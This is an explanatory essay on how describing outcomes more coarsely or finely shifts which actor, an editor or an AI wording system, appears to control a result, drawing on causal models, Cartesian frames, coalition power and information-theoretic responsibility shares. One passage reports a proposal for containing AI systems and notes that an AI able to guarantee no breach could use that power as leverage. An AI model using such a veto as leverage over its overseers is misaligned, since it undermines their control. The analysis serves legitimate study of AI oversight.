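# How the choice of outcome variables changes which actor appears to control a result

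## What it means for an actor to control an outcome

An actor controls an outcome, roughly, if it is in a position to decide what the outcome will be. Many outcomes come from two or more actors, as when a doctor and a diagnostic program arrive at a diagnosis, or a minister and a civil servant produce a policy. When people ask which of them controlled the result, the answer can depend on how finely they describe it.

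Suppose a journal editor picks one of two verdicts on a submission, approve or reject. An AI system that does not see the verdict picks one of eight wordings for the notice, each a template that fits either verdict. The journal combines the two choices and publishes the notice. There are sixteen possible texts, and the one published is an approval in wording 3.

If the result is the verdict, the editor controlled it, because approving yields an approval whatever the AI does. If the result is the wording, the AI controlled it, because it could choose any wording and the editor could not affect which one appeared. If the result is the exact text, neither of them controlled it. The editor could have kept that text out of print by rejecting, and the AI could have done so by choosing wording 2, but neither could have produced it alone. The AI may still seem to have had more to do with the exact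 text, because knowing the wording leaves only two possible texts, while knowing the verdict leaves eight. That impression relies on a different sense of "control".

### Variables and interventions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines a variable as a function that assigns one value to each possible world, or complete way things could be. A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each variable that depends on others. In the encyclopedia's example of a gas grill, the flame has four levels from 0 (off) to 3 (high). The flame level equals the gas level multiplied by the igniter variable, which is 1 if someone presses the igniter and 0 if not. How well the meat cooks equals the flame level multiplied by 1 if there is meat on the grill and 0 if not.

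An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding that variable's own equation and leaving every other equation unchanged. For example, someone who pours kerosene into a gas grill and lights a low flame has intervened on the flame, written do(Flame = 1). The meat comes out rare, but the gas level doesn't change. The flame and the gas level are correlated in ordinary use, so a low flame is good evidence of low gas, but intervening on the flame does not control the gas.

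In the editor's case the variables are the verdict V, the wording W and the text T, with the equation T = (V, W). The intervention do(V = reject) changes the text but not the wording. If the AI had read the verdict first, a further equation would run from V to W, and the editor's choice would also affect the text through the AI. None of this requires a human with intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention is a causal process from outside the system and "has no essential connection with human action", so an AI system or a thermostat can occupy the controller's place in a model.

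### Sorting results into cells

An outcome variable sorts the possible results into groups. *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question* (Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang, 2024) begins with a space of the most detailed effects under consideration and treats each effect variable as a partition of that space, a division into cells that do not overlap and together cover all of it. The verdict divides the sixteen texts into two cells of eight, the wording divides them into eight cells of two, and the exact text puts each in its own cell.

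Merging cells coarsens a variable, and splitting them refines it. For example, the encyclopedia's variable for education has six values, from no high school education up to a doctorate. A questionnaire that records only whether someone has a bachelor's degree merges the bottom three values into one and the top three into another. Granularity, the fineness or coarseness of the cells, does not rank all variables on a single scale. The verdict and the wording are both coarsenings of the exact text, but neither is a coarsening of the other. Sixteen texts can be partitioned in more than ten billion ways, nearly all of them of no interest, so choosing an outcome variable involves much more than choosing how fine it should be.

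A coarse description can be worked out from a finer one, but not the reverse. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of Amy, who has either a sandwich or spaghetti for lunch. A coarse description on which Amy has a sandwich leaves open whether Amy's socks are red or yellow, while a finer one specifies the color. The same is true of probabilities. If the AI picks each wording equally often, then do(V = approve) gives each of the eight approval texts a probability of 1/8, and these add up to a probability of 1 for approval. Knowing only that approval has a probability of 1 isn't enough to work out the probability of each text.

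Even the "exact text" is the most detailed outcome variable only because we stipulate that it is. The same words could appear in a different typeface or an hour later, and an observer who counted those differences would find far more than sixteen results.

### Uncertainty in bits

Information theory provides measures of how much one variable depends on another. The entropy of a variable is the uncertainty about its value, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has none. The mutual information between two variables, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), is how much learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y on average.

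Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a careless clerk records the result, getting it wrong a quarter of the time. The entry is equally likely to be heads or tails, so it has 1 bit of entropy. For someone who saw the coin, the entry is right with probability 3/4, so the remaining entropy is −(3/4 log₂ 3/4 + 1/4 log₂ 1/4), or about 0.81 bits. The mutual information between the coin and the entry is the difference, about 0.19 bits. Seeing the coin therefore removes less than a fifth of the uncertainty about the entry, even though the clerk is right three-quarters of the time.

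Mutual information is symmetric, so the entry carries as much information about the coin as the coin does about the entry. Control is not symmetric, since changing the entry in the book does nothing to the coin. To measure control, we can set the supposed cause by intervention and then measure the mutual information. Calcott writes in *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes* that mutual information used this way can tell us "how much control we have over one variable by manipulating another". By this measure, the coin has 0.19 bits of influence over the entry, and the entry has none over the coin.

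### Ability, difference-making and influence

With these tools it is possible to pull apart three ideas that the word "control" runs together.

Ability concerns what an actor could bring about, whatever anyone else does. The theory of Cartesian frames defines it using a table of an agent's options against everything the environment might do. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first post in Scott Garrabrant's series on the theory, an agent can ensure a set S of results if some option leads into S whatever the environment does. The agent can prevent S if some option leads outside S whatever the environment does, and S is controllable if the agent can do both. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) states these conditions separately for each of several agents, as a case with two actors requires. The editor can both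 ensure and prevent the set of eight approval texts, and so controls it. The editor and the AI can each prevent the set that contains only the approval in wording 3, but neither can ensure it, so each has a veto rather than control.

Difference-making concerns a single past occasion. The obvious test is whether the result would have been different if the actor had acted differently. By this test, both the editor and the AI made a difference to the exact text that appeared, but only the editor made a difference to whether that text was an approval.

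The test fails when each of several causes would have been enough on its own. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a window at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The window would have broken without Suzy's throw, but her throw was surely a cause. Under one repair, which the encyclopedia bases closely on a proposal by Joseph Halpern, a factor is a cause if it belongs to a smallest group of factors that together would have had to be different for the result to be different, while chosen other factors keep their actual values. Suzy's throw and Billy's form such a group, so hers counts as a cause. No repair yet matches intuition in every case. Philosophers also disagree about what kinds of things causes and effects are. The encyclopedia's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists events, facts and the values of variables as candidates,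 and anyone who chooses events must then say when a finer description picks out a different event.

Influence is an average over occasions, and mutual information under intervention measures it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, explain why an engineer might want an average. They contrast their measure with an earlier one that divides responsibility for a known outcome. Under the earlier measure, an actor's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the actor's choice decisive. Suzy's choice becomes decisive if Billy holds back, so N is 1 and her responsibility is one half. Douer and Meyer object that this measure applies to only one set of actions, after the fact. A designer dividing work between a person and a machine needs to know how much the person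 will contribute across the whole range of situations the system will encounter.

Calcott discusses a toy example, inspired by James Woodward's work, of a radio with an on-off switch and a tuning dial. The switch has two positions and the dial has many, so when the radio is on, the dial gives finer control over what comes out of the speaker. The editor resembles the switch and the AI resembles the dial, except that the dial does nothing when the radio is off, whereas the AI's wording appears whichever verdict the editor gives.

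Judging control by ability, by difference-making or by influence can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same result. Suppose wordings 1 to 4 are warm and wordings 5 to 8 are cool, and we sort the sixteen texts by whether the tone suits the verdict, as it does in warm approvals and cool rejections. Suppose also that the editor approves half the time and the AI picks all eight wordings equally often. The published text, an approval in wording 3, has a tone that suits its verdict.

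The editor's verdict and the AI's wording together determined whether the tone suited the verdict, so neither actor could ensure a match alone. Both made a difference to it, because if the editor had rejected or the AI had chosen a cool wording, with the other's choice unchanged, the tone and the verdict would have clashed. Yet neither had any influence over the match when influence is measured in bits. The chance of a suitable tone is one half whichever verdict the editor picks, so the verdict alone gives no information about the match, and the same is true of the wording.

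Ability and influence can also differ in more ordinary cases. Suppose the editor approves 99 submissions in every 100. The editor can still reject anything, and so keeps the full ability to ensure or prevent an approval. However, the entropy of the verdict has fallen from 1 bit to about 0.08 bits, and the editor's influence over it has fallen by the same amount. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) show in *Measuring Causal Specificity* that a measure of this kind is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. Every figure in bits therefore depends on an assumption about how often the actor chooses each option. Douer and Meyer describe a similar gap in automated systems, where an operator may have the authority to override every decision of the machine but, because of chance factors in the machine or its surroundings, barely change the probabilities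 of the outcomes.

### Changing the outcome or changing the actor

Changing what counts as part of the actor can also change who appears to control an outcome. This is easy to confuse with changing the outcome variable.

Who controls an outcome also depends on which parties count as one actor, even when the sixteen texts and the way of sorting them stay the same. Suppose the outcome variable is the wording, the AI's developer fixes the tone in advance as warm or cool, and the AI picks one of the four wordings in that tone. If the developer and the AI count as one actor, that actor controls which wording appears. If they count as two, neither does, because the AI cannot ensure wording 3 when the developer might have chosen the cool tone, and the developer cannot ensure it when the AI might pick wording 1. If the developer, the AI and the editor count as one actor, that actor controls the exact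 text.

Garrabrant and colleagues represent the two changes separately in their mathematics. A function from detailed worlds to coarser ones changes the level of description. An operation they call externalizing moves part of an agent's choice into the environment, so a team can be reduced to one player whose environment includes the teammates as well as the outside world. Their example is a corporation, which can be treated as one agent, a handful of departments, or a crowd of individuals that includes a janitor and a CEO.

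Measures of influence also depend on the boundary between agent and environment. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, study an agent's empowerment, which is how far it can influence what it later observes, and its plasticity, which is how far its observations can influence it. They prove that the agent's plasticity is identical to the environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment is identical to the environment's plasticity. The same influence therefore counts as empowerment or plasticity depending on which side of the boundary it is measured from.

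In experiments on blame, researchers choose which actors participants can judge. The 2026 study *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* describes cases in which an AI gives instructions and a person carries them out. In one version, the AI tells the person to make money by hacking bank accounts. In another, the AI only tells the person to make money, and the person decides to hack banks. Participants judged the person more causal and more blameworthy than the AI. They also judged difference-making, rating the outcome as more likely to have happened anyway without the AI (a mean rating of 45.88) than without the person (22.09). The next experiment added the company that had developed the AI. Participants can divide responsibility only among the actors they are given, and adding a company changes that list even when the harm is described in the same detail.

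*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that the boundary of nearly any agent can plausibly be drawn in many ways, and that the choice of causal variables can determine whether a model contains an agent. Redescribing a situation drastically enough could therefore remove one of the actors from the model. Isolating the effect of the outcome variable requires keeping the actors and their options fixed and changing only how the results are grouped.

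### Facts, questions and the right description

The editor's case suggests that, with the actors fixed, a new outcome variable changes the question about control but not the facts. Anyone who knows the sixteen texts, which choices produce them and how often each actor makes each choice can work out who controls the verdict, the wording or any other partition of the texts. Two people who disagree about whether the editor was in control may have different partitions in mind.

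But people attach consequences to "control" without specifying a partition of the outcomes. Douer and Meyer quote a United States policy that autonomous weapons must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An operator who decides whether to fire, while software selects the target and the moment, controls the use of force if the outcome is described only as firing or not firing, but not if the description includes the target and timing. A rule that does not specify which description applies leaves open whether that operator has control.

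That leads to the other question, whether any outcome variable is the right one. Eberhardt and colleagues observe that this question comes up across the sciences. Neuroscientists, for example, can now record almost every neuron in a zebrafish, or scan a whole human brain in cubes a millimetre wide, but it remains unclear how much to aggregate these measurements when relating brain activity to behaviour. Philosophers have mostly looked for the right level at which to describe the cause of a fixed effect, whereas Eberhardt and colleagues fix the cause and look for the right level at which to describe its effects. They consider only a single cause. The problem is harder with two rival actors, because the verdict best fits the editor's choice while the wording best fits the AI's.

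## What an actor can ensure, prevent and observe at different levels of description

The editor appears to control the verdict and the AI the wording because of how their choices combine. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the source of the earlier definitions of ensuring and preventing, represent these combinations in a table. The table makes it possible to prove how changing the description affects an actor's control.

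### The table of choices

A Cartesian frame has three parts, written C = (A, E, ·). A is the set of options open to an agent, E is the set of options open to its environment, and the dot is a rule that turns an option a and an option e into a possible world, a · e. A finite frame is a matrix with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each of the environment's, and a world in each entry. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* notes that this resembles the payoff table of a game, with worlds in place of payoffs. The theory describes what agents could do without modeling what they want.

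The environment may contain other agents. The editor's environment is the AI, so the editor's frame is a matrix of two rows and eight columns:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | app 1 | app 2 | app 3 | app 4 | app 5 | app 6 | app 7 | app 8 |
| Reject | rej 1 | rej 2 | rej 3 | rej 4 | rej 5 | rej 6 | rej 7 | rej 8 |

Swapping the rows and columns gives the AI's frame, in which the editor is the environment.

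An actor can ensure a set of worlds S if some row of the matrix lies entirely inside S (an a with a · e ∈ S for every e). It can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S, and it controls S if it can do both.

The editor can therefore ensure a set of texts only if the set contains all eight approvals or all eight rejections, and controls exactly two sets, the approvals and the rejections. The AI can ensure a set that contains a complete column, meaning both the approval and the rejection in some wording, and can prevent a set that contains neither text in some wording. Neither party can ensure a single text, because one text does not make up a complete row or column.

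If one party can ensure a set S, the other cannot prevent it. If the editor had a row inside S and the AI had a column outside S, the entry where they cross would be both in S and outside it. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, a later post in Garrabrant's series, describes this as a trade-off between what an agent can ensure and what its environment can prevent. So if one party controls a set, the other can neither ensure nor prevent it.

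Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, proves the same result for groups of agents and sorts an actor's power over a set into four grades. An actor with full control can both ensure and prevent the set, one with positive determination can only ensure it, one with adverse determination can only prevent it, and one with full inability can do neither. The editor and the AI each have adverse determination over the approval in wording 3. Each has full inability over the set of texts whose tone suits the verdict. Wang illustrates full inability with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin. Neither player alone can guarantee that the coins match, but the two could do so by acting together.

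Wang suggests that designers who want to contain an AI system should make it fully unable to settle the variables that matter for safety. Even a system that could only guarantee that no breach occurs might use that power as leverage. But this requirement covers only the variables that the designers name. For example, the journal's AI completely controls the wording even though it is fully unable to settle the verdict.

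### From fine worlds to coarse ones

Let p be the function that sends each world in a detailed set W to its counterpart in a coarser set V. Replacing each entry a · e of a frame over W with p(a · e) gives a frame over V. Both parties keep the same options.

If p keeps only the verdict, the editor's matrix has one row of eight approvals and one row of eight rejections, so all eight columns are the same. Garrabrant and colleagues treat duplicate columns as one column and duplicate rows as one row, because options with identical results present no real choice. That leaves a matrix of two rows and one column, in which the AI has nothing to decide. If p keeps only the wording, the two rows become duplicates and the editor has nothing to decide.

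Merging worlds usually has milder effects. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a person may or may not ask for chocolate. There are four possible environments: the available fruit is an orange or an apple, and there either is or isn't chocolate as well. If we record only how much the person enjoys the snack, with 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, the four columns reduce to two because the kind of fruit no longer matters. The person's power over getting fruit doesn't change. At both levels, the person can ensure it by not asking for chocolate but can't prevent it, because there may be no chocolate.

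*Functors and Coarse Worlds*, the fifth post in the series, states the general result. Let S be a set of fine worlds and T a set of coarse worlds, such that a fine world w is in S if and only if p(w) is in T. Then the agent can ensure S in the fine frame if and only if it can ensure T in the coarse frame, and the same holds for control.

Because S and T match, each entry a · e in any row a is in S exactly when its new label p(a · e) is in T. So the row lies entirely inside S before the relabelling exactly when it lies entirely inside T afterwards, which means the actor can ensure S exactly when it can ensure T. Each entry is also outside S exactly when its new label is outside T, so the same holds for preventing. It therefore holds for control, which is the ability to both ensure and prevent.

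Coarsening therefore never gives an actor control over a set that the actor did not already control, and never takes control of a set away if the coarse description can still express that set. What it does is reduce the number of sets that anyone can ask about. The sixteen texts have 65,536 subsets, and the verdict can express only four of them: no texts, the approvals, the rejections and all the texts. Garrabrant's posts do not count controllable sets, but the numbers for the journal follow from the definitions:

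| Outcome variable | Sets it can express | Editor controls | AI controls | Neither controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wording | 256 | 0 | 254 | 2 |
| Whether the tone suits the verdict | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Exact text | 65,536 | 2 | 52,670 | 12,864 |

The editor has the same two sets in the first and last rows. The AI's total of 52,670 does not measure how much control it has, because it includes sets such as "wording 1, or an approval in wording 2". The AI can ensure this set with wording 1 and prevent it with wording 3, but if it chooses wording 2, the editor's verdict determines whether the outcome is in the set.

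Coarsening often seems to give someone control because it replaces a question about one set of outcomes with a question about a larger set. Any actor who can ensure a set can ensure every set that contains it, and any actor who can prevent a set can prevent every subset of it. As a cell grows, actors can therefore gain the power to ensure it and lose the power to prevent it, but never the reverse.

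Adding a single text to a cell can replace shared vetoes with full control by one party. If a cell holds only the approval in wording 3, both parties can prevent it and neither can ensure it. If the rejection in wording 3 is added, the AI can ensure the cell and the editor can no longer prevent it. If approvals are added instead, nothing changes with seven in the cell, because the AI can still avoid it by choosing the remaining wording. Adding the eighth approval removes the AI's veto and lets the editor ensure the cell.

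### What an actor can observe

An actor who can see what the other has done often has more power. Suppose the AI reads the verdict before it picks a wording. Its options are now 64 policies, such as "wording 1 after an approval, wording 5 after a rejection". It can ensure that the tone suits the verdict or that the two clash, so it now controls whether they match. Before, it could ensure neither. The editor still controls the verdict.

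In a Cartesian frame, an agent can observe S if it can make its choice depend on S. Formally, for every pair of options a₀ and a₁, the agent must have an option a that matches a₀ inside S and a₁ outside it. That is, for every e, a · e = a₀ · e if a · e is in S, and a · e = a₁ · e if it is not. In the example from *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, someone who knows the weather can take an umbrella, leave it, take it only in rain or take it only in sun. These options include every way of combining "take it" and "leave it" according to the weather, so this person can observe whether it is raining. Someone with only the first two options cannot observe this, because neither option depends on the weather.

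On this definition, no agent can observe what it controls, provided that the environment has at least one option. Suppose some column has an entry a₀ · e outside S and an entry a₁ · e inside it. To observe S, the agent would need an option that copies a₀ inside S and a₁ outside S. That option can have no entry in this column, because an entry inside S would have to equal a₀ · e, which is outside, and an entry outside S would have to equal a₁ · e, which is inside. So when an agent can observe S, every column lies wholly inside or wholly outside S, and the agent's choice doesn't affect whether the outcome is in S.

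Observation does not survive a change of description in the way that control does. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* shows this with an AI that receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. The AI has six strategies, and a world consists of whether the number was prime, whether the answer was accurate, and whether the AI ended up hot from using energy:

| Strategy | Number is prime | Number is not prime |
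|---|---|---|
| Compute, answer correctly | accurate, hot | accurate, hot |
| Compute, answer incorrectly | inaccurate, hot | inaccurate, hot |
| Say "prime" without thinking | accurate, cold | inaccurate, cold |
| Say "not prime" without thinking | inaccurate, cold | accurate, cold |
| Waste energy, say "prime" | accurate, hot | inaccurate, hot |
| Waste energy, say "not prime" | inaccurate, hot | accurate, hot |

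To observe whether the number is prime, the AI would need an option that gives the same outcome as "say 'prime' without thinking" when the number is prime and "say 'not prime' without thinking" when it isn't. That option would be accurate and cold in both columns. The only row that is accurate in both columns is hot, so the AI cannot observe primality under this description.

If we delete the heat from every entry, the first row contains "accurate" twice, which is what the missing option required. Only four different rows remain, and they cover every combination of accurate and inaccurate answers, so the AI has an option for every conditional policy. It can observe primality only on the coarse description, even though both descriptions include whether the number was prime.

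Control and observation behave differently under relabelling because control depends only on whether an entry falls inside S, which relabelling preserves, while observation depends on whether two entries are the same world. Identical worlds remain identical after relabelling, so an agent can still observe on the coarse description anything it could observe on the fine one, if the coarse description can express it. But different worlds may receive the same coarse label, which can give the agent an observation it did not have before.

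The journal's AI illustrates both results. Suppose it takes one second to read the verdict, but can also choose a wording instantly without reading. If the description leaves out how long the AI took, the AI can observe the verdict. If the description includes the time, the AI cannot observe it, because no option instantly produces wording 1 after an approval and wording 5 after a rejection. Under both descriptions, the AI still controls whether the tone suits the verdict.

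A reader could fairly object that the AI plainly reads the verdict in either case, and that the definition is too strict about what counts as copying an option. The definition is also very lenient in places. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* acknowledges that a powerless bystander with a single option can "observe" everything, because there are no two options to combine. The editor is in this position when the outcome is the wording alone, and so counts as observing wording they may never have seen. The definition captures whether an actor's choices could depend on a fact without leaving any other trace in the description, which is narrower than the everyday idea of knowing the fact.

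### The powers of coalitions

The idea of ensuring appeared decades earlier in social choice theory, which studies how groups reach decisions. *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (Moulin and Peleg, 1982) studies the power of coalitions on voting committees. An effectivity function lists, for each coalition, the sets of outcomes within which it can force the result. A coalition can force a set if its members can jointly choose actions that put the result in that set whatever everyone else does. If we treat the coalition as the agent and everyone else as the environment, this is Garrabrant's definition of ensuring.

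*Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms*, a survey by Peleg and Holzman (2017), includes an example from Allan Gibbard with the same structure as the journal. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one, and each has the right to choose which to wear, so there are four possible outcomes. The first person can ensure that the outcome is one of the two in which their own shirt is white, or one of the two in which it is blue. The second person has the same power over their own shirt. Neither can force any single outcome.

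Together, the editor and the AI can force all four, because effectivity functions that come from actual procedures are superadditive. This means that if one coalition can force B₁, and another with no members in common can force B₂, the two together can force the overlap of B₁ and B₂. The editor has power over approvals and the AI has power over wording 3, so together they can force one exact text.

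Gibbard used the shirts to raise a problem for individual rights. Suppose the first person wants the shirts to match and the second wants them to differ. Whatever they wear, one of them would rather have chosen differently, so no outcome is stable, even though each has complete control over a shirt. Peleg and Holzman analyse the problem by listing both the sets of outcomes that a coalition can force and the sets that the others cannot stop it from reaching. For the first person, matching shirts are only on the second list, because there is a matching shirt for whatever the second person wears, but the first person has to choose without knowing which it is. Seeing the second person's shirt first would let the first person force a match, just as reading the verdict gave the AI control over whether the tone was suitable.

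Effectivity functions have the advantage of covering every coalition at once, whereas a Cartesian frame separates a single agent from everything else. However, they record only the sets of outcomes an actor can force, not the options that force them. Two procedures can give every actor the same powers and still differ in what an actor can observe, so a list of powers is not enough to determine how observation depends on the description.

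### When nothing is certain

All of these definitions require guarantees, and even a tiny chance of failure breaks a guarantee. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* adds a third possibility to the umbrella example, in which a meteor hits the Earth before the agent is born. The agent can't ensure any set that leaves out the meteor world and can't prevent any set that includes it, so the agent no longer controls anything.

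The same would happen at the journal if its server failed one time in a million and published nothing. The editor could ensure "an approval or nothing" but could not prevent it, because the server might also fail after a rejection. A coarser outcome variable would not restore the editor's control, because every set of coarse outcomes corresponds to a set of fine outcomes, and the editor now controls none of those.

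Garrabrant's remedy is an operation called "assume", which deletes columns from the matrix. If we assume that the server works, the editor controls the verdict again. People often mean this conditional control when they say that someone is in control, but it doesn't distinguish a server that fails once in a million times from one that fails every other day. Distinguishing them requires probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave to future work.

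Adding probabilities to a model does not make forcing a matter of degree if the definition of forcing stays as strict as before. Peleg and Holzman describe decision schemes in which the actors' choices lead to a lottery over outcomes. A coalition can force a set of outcomes only if every outcome with a positive probability falls inside it, so it cannot force the set if there is even a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome outside it. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) generalises effectivity functions in a logic whose statements can be true to a degree. Forcing is then no longer all-or-nothing, though a degree of truth is not the same as a probability.

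A simpler fix is to set a threshold. An actor ensures S at level q if some option makes the probability of S at least q whatever the other actor does, and prevents S at level q if some option makes the probability that S does not happen at least q whatever the other actor does. If the server fails once in a thousand times, the editor ensures an approval at level 0.999 and prevents one at level 1.

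The result about coarsening also holds for this version if each coarse set has the same probability as the fine set it stands for. Stuart Armstrong's slides on "generalised models" include two conditions that guarantee this when each fine world has exactly one coarse counterpart. No fine set may be more probable than its coarse image, and no coarse set may be more probable than the set of fine worlds that map to it. Under these conditions, each row gives S and its coarse counterpart T the same probability in every column, so the earlier proof works with "probability at least q" in place of "entirely inside".

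The threshold q must be above one half to rule out one actor being able to ensure an outcome that another can prevent. If the editor could ensure S at level q and the AI could prevent it at the same level, the probabilities of S and its opposite would add up to at least 2q. Since those probabilities add up to 1, q could be at most one half. At exactly one half, both actors can have these powers. An AI that picks its wording at random gives a suitable tone a probability of one half whatever the verdict, and an editor who decides the verdict by tossing a coin gives an unsuitable tone the same probability whatever the wording.

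Whether an actor controls a result can depend on which probability threshold above one half we choose. An actor who can move the chance of approval anywhere between 20 and 80 per cent controls the verdict at a threshold of 0.75 but not at 0.9. We don't need a threshold if we measure influence in bits.

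## Shares of influence measured in bits

Influence in bits is an average over occasions, so it needs neither guarantees nor a threshold. It can also be calculated for each actor and every outcome variable, including variables that nobody controls. To calculate it for the journal, suppose that the editor approves half of all submissions, that the AI picks each of the eight wordings equally often, and that the two choices are independent.

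### The journal's sixteen texts

The sixteen texts are then equally likely, so the exact text has an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Learning the verdict leaves eight possible texts, or 3 bits of uncertainty, so the editor's influence is 4 − 3 = 1 bit. Learning the wording leaves two possible texts, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the AI's influence is 4 − 1 = 3 bits. Dividing each actor's influence by the 4-bit total, I(X; Y)/H(Y), gives the editor a share of 25% and the AI a share of 75%.

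Other ways of sorting the same texts give very different shares:

| Outcome variable | Total (bits) | Editor (bits) | AI (bits) | Editor's share | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 4 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 75% |
| Verdict and tone | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Verdict | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Wording | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Whether it is the approval in wording 3 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 19% | 63% |
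| Whether the tone suits the verdict | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

"Verdict and tone" divides the texts into four groups, such as warm approvals and cool rejections. The editor determines one of its two bits and the AI determines the other.

Either actor can block the approval in wording 3, but the AI's choice blocks it seven times in eight and the editor's only half the time, so the AI has about three times as much influence over whether it appears. The shares in the last two rows don't add up to 100% because the effect of one actor's choice there depends on the other's.

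### Why merging results cannot add influence

Every actor has at least as many bits in the first row of the table as in any other. This follows from the data-processing inequality. If Z is a function of Y, as the verdict is of the exact text, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y) for any X.

Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, gives a short proof. The information that Y and Z together carry about X is the information in Z plus whatever Y adds for someone who already knows Z. It is also the information in Y plus whatever Z adds for someone who already knows Y:

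I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y)

I(X; Z | Y) is zero because anyone who knows Y can work out Z. The information that Y carries about X is therefore the information in Z plus whatever Y adds once Z is known. That added amount can't be negative, so Z can't carry more information about X than Y does.

Coarsening a result reduces an actor's influence by exactly the information the actor's choice still gives about the detailed result once we know the coarse one. When we replace the exact text with the verdict, the AI loses all 3 of its bits. The editor loses none, because the editor's choice gives no further information about the text once we know the verdict.

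The inequality allows mutual information to fall when results are merged, but *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that a one-to-one renaming leaves it unchanged. Merging an actor's options can also reduce it. If we record only whether the AI chose a warm or a cool wording, that record carries 1 bit about the exact text instead of 3.

An actor's share can still rise, because coarsening also reduces the total. It rises whenever coarsening removes a smaller fraction of the actor's influence than of the total uncertainty. When the outcome changes from the exact text to the verdict, the editor's influence stays at 1 bit while the total falls from 4 bits to 1, so the editor's share rises from 25% to 100%. The journal could truthfully give its authors the 100% figure and its software supplier the 25% figure.

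Extra detail can also shrink everyone's share. If the journal publishes each notice from one of sixteen servers, picked at random, and we count the server as part of the result, the total rises to 8 bits. The editor and the AI each have the same influence in bits as before, but the editor's share falls to 12.5% and the AI's to 37.5%. The random choice of server accounts for the remaining half.

### A share of the words on the page

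*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calculates shares like these for real text. It measures how surprising a text would be if the language model had produced it without a prompt, −log p(y). The human contribution is the fraction of that surprise that the human's prompt removes. In one real conversation, where a user asked ChatGPT to edit or rewrite some text, the human contribution was 92.86%. In another, where the user asked for help with creative writing, it was 16.14%.

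Annotators agreed with the measure's ranking on 95.93% of 1,500 pairs of texts when judging which text in each pair contained more human contribution. However, Xie and colleagues included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left out the hardest comparisons.

The outcome variable is the exact sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces. A person who supplies the whole argument of an essay but leaves the phrasing to the model will usually get a smaller share than if the outcome variable recorded only the argument. Xie and colleagues recognise that texts with similar meanings can get different scores. They tested the effect by asking a model for news articles in four styles, including formal, informal and storytelling, and found that style made little difference. But they scored every version on its exact tokens, so the test does not show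 what the human's share of the meaning would be.

Their measure also applies to one text at a time, but the data-processing inequality guarantees nothing about single texts. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) states that, under this inequality, coarse-graining does not raise mutual information "on average". Suppose a prompt asks for a rejection letter, and the model replies with one it was just as likely to write without the prompt. The human contributed 0 bits to that exact text. But if the prompt raised the probability of a rejection letter from 1/16 to 1, the human contributed 4 bits to the reply being a rejection letter.

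### The ResQu model

Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, calculates a share for a person who works with an automated system. Z is the action that the two of them finally carry out. The human's share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | the automation's variables) / H(Z)

The automation's variables are everything it measured, concluded and recommended. The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once these variables are known. The model assumes that nothing else adds noise, so this remaining uncertainty must come from the human. The human's share is 0 if the automation fully determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of the automation.

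When the outcome is the exact text at the journal, knowing the wording leaves 1 of the 4 bits of uncertainty, so the editor's ResQu share is 25%, the same as before. Douer and Meyer contrast their formula with Theil's uncertainty coefficient, the fraction by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The shares in the table above use Theil's coefficient. The two formulas give the same shares for the first four rows but different shares for the last two.

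The main demonstration is an autonomous weapon that classifies each object it detects as a target or not, while an operator decides whether to engage it. The operator and the machine observe different properties of the object, and the operator also sees the machine's classification. The operator can ensure or prevent any engagement. Yet if the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator to the difference between targets and other objects, the operator's share falls below 20%, because a rational operator will mostly follow the machine's classification. When the two are equally sensitive, the operator's share is 60–80% if both are poor at the task and 40–60% if both are good.

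The share can also rise because the operator and the machine's designers disagree about how serious different errors are. In one case where the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share is below 10% if the operator and designers agree and 40–50% if their thresholds for engaging differ more than tenfold. A high share therefore means that the operator's actions are hard to predict from the machine's output. It doesn't show that the operator improved the decision, since an operator who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%.

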